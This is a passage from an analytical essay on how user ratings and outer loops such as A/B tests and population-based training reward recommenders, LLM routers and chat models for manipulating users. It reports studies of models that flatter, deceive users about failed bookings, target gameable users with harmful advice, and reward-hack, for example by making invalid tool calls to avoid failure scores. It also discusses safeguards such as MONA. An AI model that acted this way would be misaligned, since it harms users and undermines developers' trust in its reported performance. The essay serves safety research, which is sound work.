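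Population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval between comparisons was a single round, so a longer time horizon can't be the only cause. The reward in any round depends on the previous action, and a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round. Steady cooperators therefore score 0 and steady defectors −0.5, so comparing a single round is enough to favour the cooperators.

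Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one, A, starts to defect. A scores 0.5 and the others score 0, so the outer loop replaces another learner, B, with a copy of A. In the next round, B scores 0.5 because it defects after cooperating, but A scores −0.5. A round later, both defectors score −0.5 and the other three still score 0. The outer loop then begins to replace the defectors with copies of cooperators. If nothing else changes, all five soon cooperate again.

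### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning, another standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma test even without an outer loop. It estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. With γ at 0, these estimates are averages of the immediate rewards. In 10% of rounds the learner explored by picking one of the two actions at random, so it took the action it didn't prefer in 5% of rounds.

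The averages depend on what the learner has mostly been doing, because that determines the previous action. The table follows from the rewards above.

| What the learner mostly does | Average reward when it cooperates | Average reward when it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defects | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Within each row, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. But the learner gets most of its data on each action during periods when it mostly takes that action. It therefore tends to compare −0.05 for cooperating with −0.45 for defecting, which makes cooperation look better.

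The two estimates then stay close. While the learner mostly cooperates, its occasional defections earn 0.45 on average, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises. Once that estimate passes the one for cooperating, the learner switches to mostly defecting. Defecting now earns −0.45 on average, and the learner does it 19 times as often as before, so the estimate falls quickly and the learner switches back. As a result, it spends most of its time cooperating.

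In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90%, and the pattern persisted in much longer runs. But only 10 of the 30 runs failed this way. The failures also needed a special start, with the learner in the state that follows cooperation and with an invented memory of having earned −0.5 by defecting. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. So setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but these runs aren't evidence that Q-learning often fails without a special start.

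REINFORCE avoids the problem here because it draws each action independently, with probabilities that change gradually. Its previous action is therefore nearly unrelated to its current one, and defecting keeps its advantage of 0.5 in the averages.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates in one copy and then moves on, the next learner there gets the benefit. Cooperating then reduces the learner's own reward by 0.5 and helps a rival, so the outer loop no longer selects for it.

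Context swapping reduced long-run behaviour in both unit tests to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning version, swapping prevented the failure in every run.

### A toy news recommender

The unit tests show that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive, but they have little in common with a real service. Krueger and colleagues therefore also built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each step, one user arrives and the recommender, a small neural network, predicts what she will click on and chooses the top story. Two things then change:

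- Her type's loyalty rises in proportion to its interest in the top story, which makes users of that type more likely to arrive later.
- Her type's interest in that kind of story rises, at the expense of its other interests.

The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning what people like, attracting users who are easy to predict, or narrowing users' interests. Its own training accounts only for the accuracy of each prediction.

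Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training, which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left.

Faster learning alone might explain faster change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those in the outer loop had caused larger shifts in both users and interests when accuracy was above 60%, but smaller shifts when it was below. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. The comparison is suggestive but confounded, because shifting the users is itself a way to reach high accuracy.

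The simulation's rules also guarantee some shift whatever the recommender does, so the experiment is evidence that an outer loop can increase the shift, not that real news sites lose all but one type of reader. The results held only when the site began with a fairly even mix of users and their loyalty changed faster than their interests.

Context swapping didn't work in this simulation. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly slowed learning, and with the outer loop, the shifts were about as large as before. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site become different from one another. A recommender that moves from a site full of sports fans to one full of music fans has to relearn what to recommend, whereas the copies in the unit tests stayed much the same.

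### Outer loops around a router

Krueger and colleagues did not study routers, so applying their results to routing is an inference. It is a natural one because companies often tune a router's settings, or A/B test two versions and keep the winner. These outer loops can reward effects on users that the router's own update rule ignores.

In a hypothetical test, each user stays with one version of a router for several weeks. Users of Version A send ten requests a week and rate the answers 0.80 on average. Users of Version B give an average rating of 0.77, but they come back more often and send eleven requests a week.

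| | Average rating | Requests per user per week | Total rating per user per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.80 | 10 | 8.00 |
| Version B | 0.77 | 11 | 8.47 |

A company keeps Version A if it compares average ratings, but if it compares return visits or the sum of all ratings, it keeps Version B and so rewards Version B's effect on return visits.

Leaving return visits out of the comparison would not fully solve the problem. Population-based training compared learners on the result of a single round and still favoured cooperators, because that result depended on what each learner had done before. Similarly, if a company compared versions using only the ratings from the last day of a test, a version that had already driven away the harshest critics would have an advantage, because the remaining users give higher ratings.

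If the company picks a version at random for every request, both versions serve the same people, and Version A benefits as much from Version B's extra visits as Version B does. This form of context swapping would hide the incentive to change who comes back, but the company could no longer measure which version makes people stay.

An outer loop can only reward effects that occur in its data. Taberner-Miller tuned ParetoBandit on recorded prompts, so no setting could score better by changing what users asked next. Tuning on live traffic would allow this.

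Selection in a company is also much weaker than in these experiments, which used populations of up to 1,000 learners and sometimes copied the winners after every round. A company that compares two routers each month makes twelve choices a year, and a router that only picks from a few models may not affect users enough for those choices to matter. But engineers can design a router to bring users back and test whether it does, instead of waiting for a useful variation to arise by chance.

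The Q-learning result may apply to routers, since LinUCB also estimates rewards from past averages. Suppose good answers make users more generous with their next rating, and the router has no feature that records this. A strong model that the router uses for long stretches would then get ratings from users already in a good mood, while a model it tries only occasionally would get ratings at other times or from users in other moods. The averages would partly measure the effect of earlier answers. Nobody has shown that this happens in a router, and the Q-learning failures needed special starting conditions, so the outer loop is the better-supported concern.

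### Scoring a system as if its users had not changed

Context swapping moves learners around but leaves their score alone. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the score instead. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. People's political views are an example. The score then counts only those effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. In symbols, the value of action a is

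U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the path that the delicate part would have taken under a default action ā. Since Z_ā doesn't depend on a, the agent gets no credit for changing the delicate part.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent could push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and earns 10. With the person's position as the delicate part, the agent evaluates the short way as if he would still be standing there even after a push, so it takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes in his position but has no incentive to cause them.

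They then tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as the delicate part. In three versions of the method, the outer loop scored each recommender as if interests had stayed at their starting values, developed as they would under random recommendations, or followed a simple forecast. Over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it later. Farquhar and colleagues explain that swapping slows early learning but eventually makes the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift. They also note that swapping only weakens the incentive, because a learner eventually returns to each copy of the site.

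An operator could use a similar score to compare routers. Suppose a test starts with half easygoing users and half demanding ones. Version A gets average ratings of 0.85 from the easygoing users and 0.75 from the demanding ones, and nobody leaves. Version B gets 0.90 and 0.60, and so many demanding users leave that 90% of those remaining are easygoing.

| | Average rating from remaining users | Average rating with the original mix |
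|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Version B | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Version B comes out ahead in the usual comparison, but weighting the ratings by the original mix of users puts Version A ahead. This weighting is simpler than Farquhar and colleagues' method, but it works only if the company can tell the two groups apart and still has some demanding users to ask.

The method also leaves the operator with a difficult choice. In the news test, Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate but not loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly build loyalty by being good. The recommenders still had an incentive to increase loyalty, and loyalty changed about as much as before. A router scored the same way could still learn to maximize return visits. To prevent this, its operator would have to treat return visits as delicate too, but then the router would get no credit for people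 who come back because its answers were useful.

Removing the incentive to change users' preferences doesn't stop them from changing. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method is therefore safe only when unintended influence is mostly harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish what would have happened to the delicate part, so the operator needs a simulation or further assumptions. For a chatbot, that means a believable model of how users' habits and preferences change.

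### Myopic training as a safeguard

Some researchers want to use myopia to make advanced AI systems safer. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger discusses an agent that has γ set to 0 and imitates a human. Such an agent would have no reason to imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. The drawback is that many useful tasks require planning.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety benefit without losing the planning. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximizes

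immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to take useful first steps, but the foresight comes from the overseer instead of from the rewards that follow. Filan (2025), who interviewed one of the researchers, describes the method as training an agent on a person's sense of whether its actions are generally good.

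In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made it easier for incorrect code to pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on more thorough separate tests. Both versions used the same reward scheme and differed only in that the MONA version got no credit at the test-writing step for how easily its code passed later.

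The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task after the agent's first step, and used the result as the approval for that step. The agent again learned to exploit the scoring across both steps, even though its training was still myopic. They conclude that approval should depend on whether an action looks sensible to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards.

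A router could use the same update rule with two different kinds of reward. A judge might approve of sending a legal question to a strong model because a mistake could have serious consequences. That reward reflects the judge's foresight but doesn't depend on what the user does later. If the reward were return visits instead, it would include the later effect of the routing choice, and setting γ to 0 would no longer exclude that effect. An outer loop that chose between MONA-trained versions by their final results could weaken MONA's protection in a similar way.

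MONA also doesn't help when a single action is enough to exploit the reward. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, because a flattering answer can earn a good rating immediately. A myopic router that learns from thumbs-up ratings could therefore still favour a flattering model.

Farquhar and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with another objection, that a system may learn to plan internally even if its training is myopic. This is hardly a concern for LinUCB, whose linear estimates can't encode a plan, but it could matter for routers that are themselves language models, such as xRouter. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar's team advised developers to monitor for exploits first. They proposed MONA only for future systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

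Little independent evidence has appeared since then. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined a small grid game from the MONA paper, in which an agent can block a camera and then collect its reward twice. In the original researchers' released data, an ordinary agent did this 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

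Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned estimate, which is closer to what a real operator would have. The best of these agents never blocked the camera to score twice, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little learning, and training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to discover the exploit, so the fact that it never used the exploit is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

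## GPT-4o's April 2025 update and simulated users: what ratings teach a model

Several developers have published the results of using ratings to train the models that write answers. These models flattered people, ended conversations too soon and, in simulations, encouraged drug use. A router doesn't write answers, but it can send people to a model that behaves this way. The research papers contain no direct evidence of what a router would favour if it learned from its own users' ratings.

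### GPT-4o: one more reward signal

When OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning, several reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update of 24 and 25 April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

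Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.08 to the flattering answer's score. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem, because any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.12, while all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04.

The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive user data. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring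 the previous version.

OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published a comparison of the model with and without the ratings signal. The episode is therefore good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed here.

### The version people came back to

Later reporting suggests that return visits also played a part. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had built many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful. Four employees said that users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that this version, known internally as HH, was too eager to keep conversations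 going, but OpenAI released it anyway.

If this is right, the ratings rewarded approval during training, and the A/B test, acting as an outer loop, then rewarded engagement.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help only if OpenAI measured satisfaction by something other than daily return visits, because HH had reportedly done well on those too. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments that also suggest sycophancy can bring users back. People who had used a sycophantic AI felt more in the right and were more likely to say they would use it again, though the experiments didn't measure whether they did.

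OpenAI withdrew HH within days, despite its good metrics. The complaints came from its most vocal users, and without the A/B results outsiders can't tell whether most people disliked HH. The version OpenAI restored, GG, was also too sycophantic, according to Altman. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Most of these cases presumably involved other versions, since HH was live for only a few days.

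OpenAI says it watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025, after users complained that the less flattering GPT-5 was cold, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on ratings from users who reward harmful answers. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and simulated the users with other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated ones as bad examples.

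The model became harmful within a few rounds in all four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users to drink, steal or use violence if they already wanted to.
- When a booking tool failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something risky, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

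Most real users would not reward all of this, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from details in their profiles and give them harmful answers, while treating the others appropriately. In one demonstration, two nearly identical users got opposite advice because their listed character traits differed. The model also learned to single out gameable users when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible.

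A made-up example shows why 2% is enough. Suppose ordinary users rate an honest answer 0.8 and a harmful one 0.1, while gameable users rate the honest answer 0.2 and the harmful one 0.9.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers for everyone | 0.116 |
| Honest answers for everyone | 0.788 |
| Harmful answers for gameable users only | 0.802 |

Training on ratings favours the last policy, although it raises the average by only 0.014. An operator watching the average would see a slight improvement.

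Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. Those tests missed most of the problem anyway, since the trained model scored about the same as the original when 2% of users were gameable.

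They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from inventing successful bookings to nudging people away from booking, a form of deception the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through.

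All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that one setting, in which users enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated the chatbot more highly, was unrealistic. The experiments are better evidence of how training on gameable ratings affects a model than of how common such ratings are. The model became manipulative even though the conversations lasted only one or two turns.

### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

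Real users have since provided some evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant to attract heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and added its score to their usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested each of three versions on at least a million prompts from live users.

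| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The answers became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

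So training for approval made the model end conversations, which is roughly the opposite of optimizing for engagement. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users, those with a share of hearts ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation between users doesn't show that producing more hearts will bring people back.

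Another Meta team set out to increase engagement directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. One of them scored 19.4% higher on a measure of how much active users engaged.

Nie and colleagues nevertheless found predicted thumbs-ups unsuitable as a direct reward in online training. Users tend to rate final answers but not clarifying questions, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, where pleasantries are common, and this reproduced the sycophancy problem seen in ChatGPT. The researchers used the predictions only to help rank finished answers when selecting training examples, and their main reward came from trained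 annotators.

That reward could also fail to predict engagement. The twelfth version had a win rate of 70.7% on user traffic under the team's reward model, well above the usual range, but live engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### Cursor: learning from code that people keep

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on what programmers do with its suggestions. For Tab, its autocomplete model, Cursor described a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

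0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so showing it pays only when p is above 25%. A reward that counted only acceptances would favour showing a suggestion every time, however unlikely people were to want it.

Composer, Cursor's code-editing model, learns from users much faster than ChatGPT is known to. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a newly trained version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Code that people keep is better evidence that the model helped them than a thumbs up, though people also keep code with bugs they haven't noticed.

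Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the fall in edits and changed the reward. At Meta, the ratings had discouraged clarifying questions, so the direction of the bias depends on what the reward leaves out.

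The same record-keeping mistake would skew a router's choices. Suppose Model A solves 75 of 100 requests, while Model B crashes on the 30 hardest and solves 60 of the other 70. If the log leaves out crashes, Model B's success rate is 86%, and the router will choose it over Model A.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done notice when something fails. This is reasonable for code that doesn't run, but less reassuring for flattery, which some people reward. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking by Composer 2.5 on synthetic coding tasks, so such problems don't come only from live users.

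### Choosing an answer and writing one

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to choose between models and to train what a model writes. They tested this on a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. A model predicted how users would behave after each answer, including whether they would agree, gain an insight or return within some number of days. The main reward combined 26 of these predictions.

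To test the effect of choosing among answers, the researchers generated several at each turn and kept the one with the highest score. The users were simulated, and a separate model predicted whether they would return. Choosing only for user agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that the full reward did. Rewards of this kind also led the simulated users to write shorter messages, so they showed less distress mainly because they disclosed less. Choosing among answers is therefore enough to produce sycophancy, even when all the answers come from the same underlying model.

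Reinforcement learning on the full reward caused different problems. The chatbot's answers grew from 116 to 253 words without much added content. Users agreed less and gained fewer insights, although the reward was supposed to encourage agreement and insight. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reward can be safe for choosing between answers but unsafe for training.

A router has even less power than their selection system, because it must choose before any answer exists. For a given request, let r(y) be the expected approval of an answer y, and let Yₘ be the answer that model m would write. Then

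max over m of E[r(Yₘ)] ≤ E[max over m of r(Yₘ)] ≤ max over y of r(y)

The first quantity is the highest approval a router can achieve, which it gets by picking the model with the highest expected approval. The second is the approval achieved by a system that generates every model's answer and keeps the best. The third is the limit for a model that can learn to write anything. If two models each please a user half the time, independently, a router gets 50% approval whichever it picks. A system that keeps the better of the two answers gets 75%, and a model trained for approval might get close to 100%.

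### Where approval sends the traffic

A router can still do harm within that limit. For example, it might choose among three fixed models for a service where half the requests are about coding and half ask for personal advice. Approval is the share of answers that users like, and accuracy is the share that an expert would call correct or sound.

| | Coding, approval | Coding, accuracy | Advice, approval | Advice, accuracy |
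|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Model B | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model C | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Averaged over both subjects, C has the highest approval (0.82, against 0.76 for B and 0.70 for A) and the lowest accuracy. The next table shows where three routers end up sending requests.

| Router | Coding goes to | Advice goes to | Approval | Accuracy |
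|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for approval, can't see the subject | C | C | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Rewarded for approval, sees the subject | A | C | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | A | A | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Exploration doesn't help the first router, because C does have the highest average approval. Giving a router the subject raises overall accuracy from 0.72 to 0.79, but people who ask for advice still get the least accurate model.

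Adding accuracy to the reward works only if accuracy has enough weight. If the two weights sum to 1, the router sends advice questions to C when accuracy's weight is below 56%, to B when it is between 56% and 67%, and to A only when it is above 67%.

A router that also receives information about the user could target people much as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. If it sent 2% of advice-seekers to C and the rest to A, average accuracy on advice would fall only from 88% to 87.6%. The operator would probably not notice, but the users sent to C would get sound advice 66% of the time instead of 88%.

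On any one request, the router's approval cannot be higher than that of its most-approved model, so no router choosing among these three can average above 0.87. It also cannot give worse advice than C does, or manipulate users in a way that none of the models does. These limits do not apply to a model trained on the same ratings.

However, this limit can change when the models do. OpenAI released HH, its April update, under the existing name GPT-4o. If live users had rated HH as highly as the A/B testers did, an online router trained on thumbs-up ratings would have sent GPT-4o more traffic that weekend. Forgetting old scores, which helps a router detect that a model has got worse, would have made the shift faster. Developers paid for routed requests would also have a reason to train their models for high ratings, which could make the router's top-rated model more flattering even if the router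 stayed the same.
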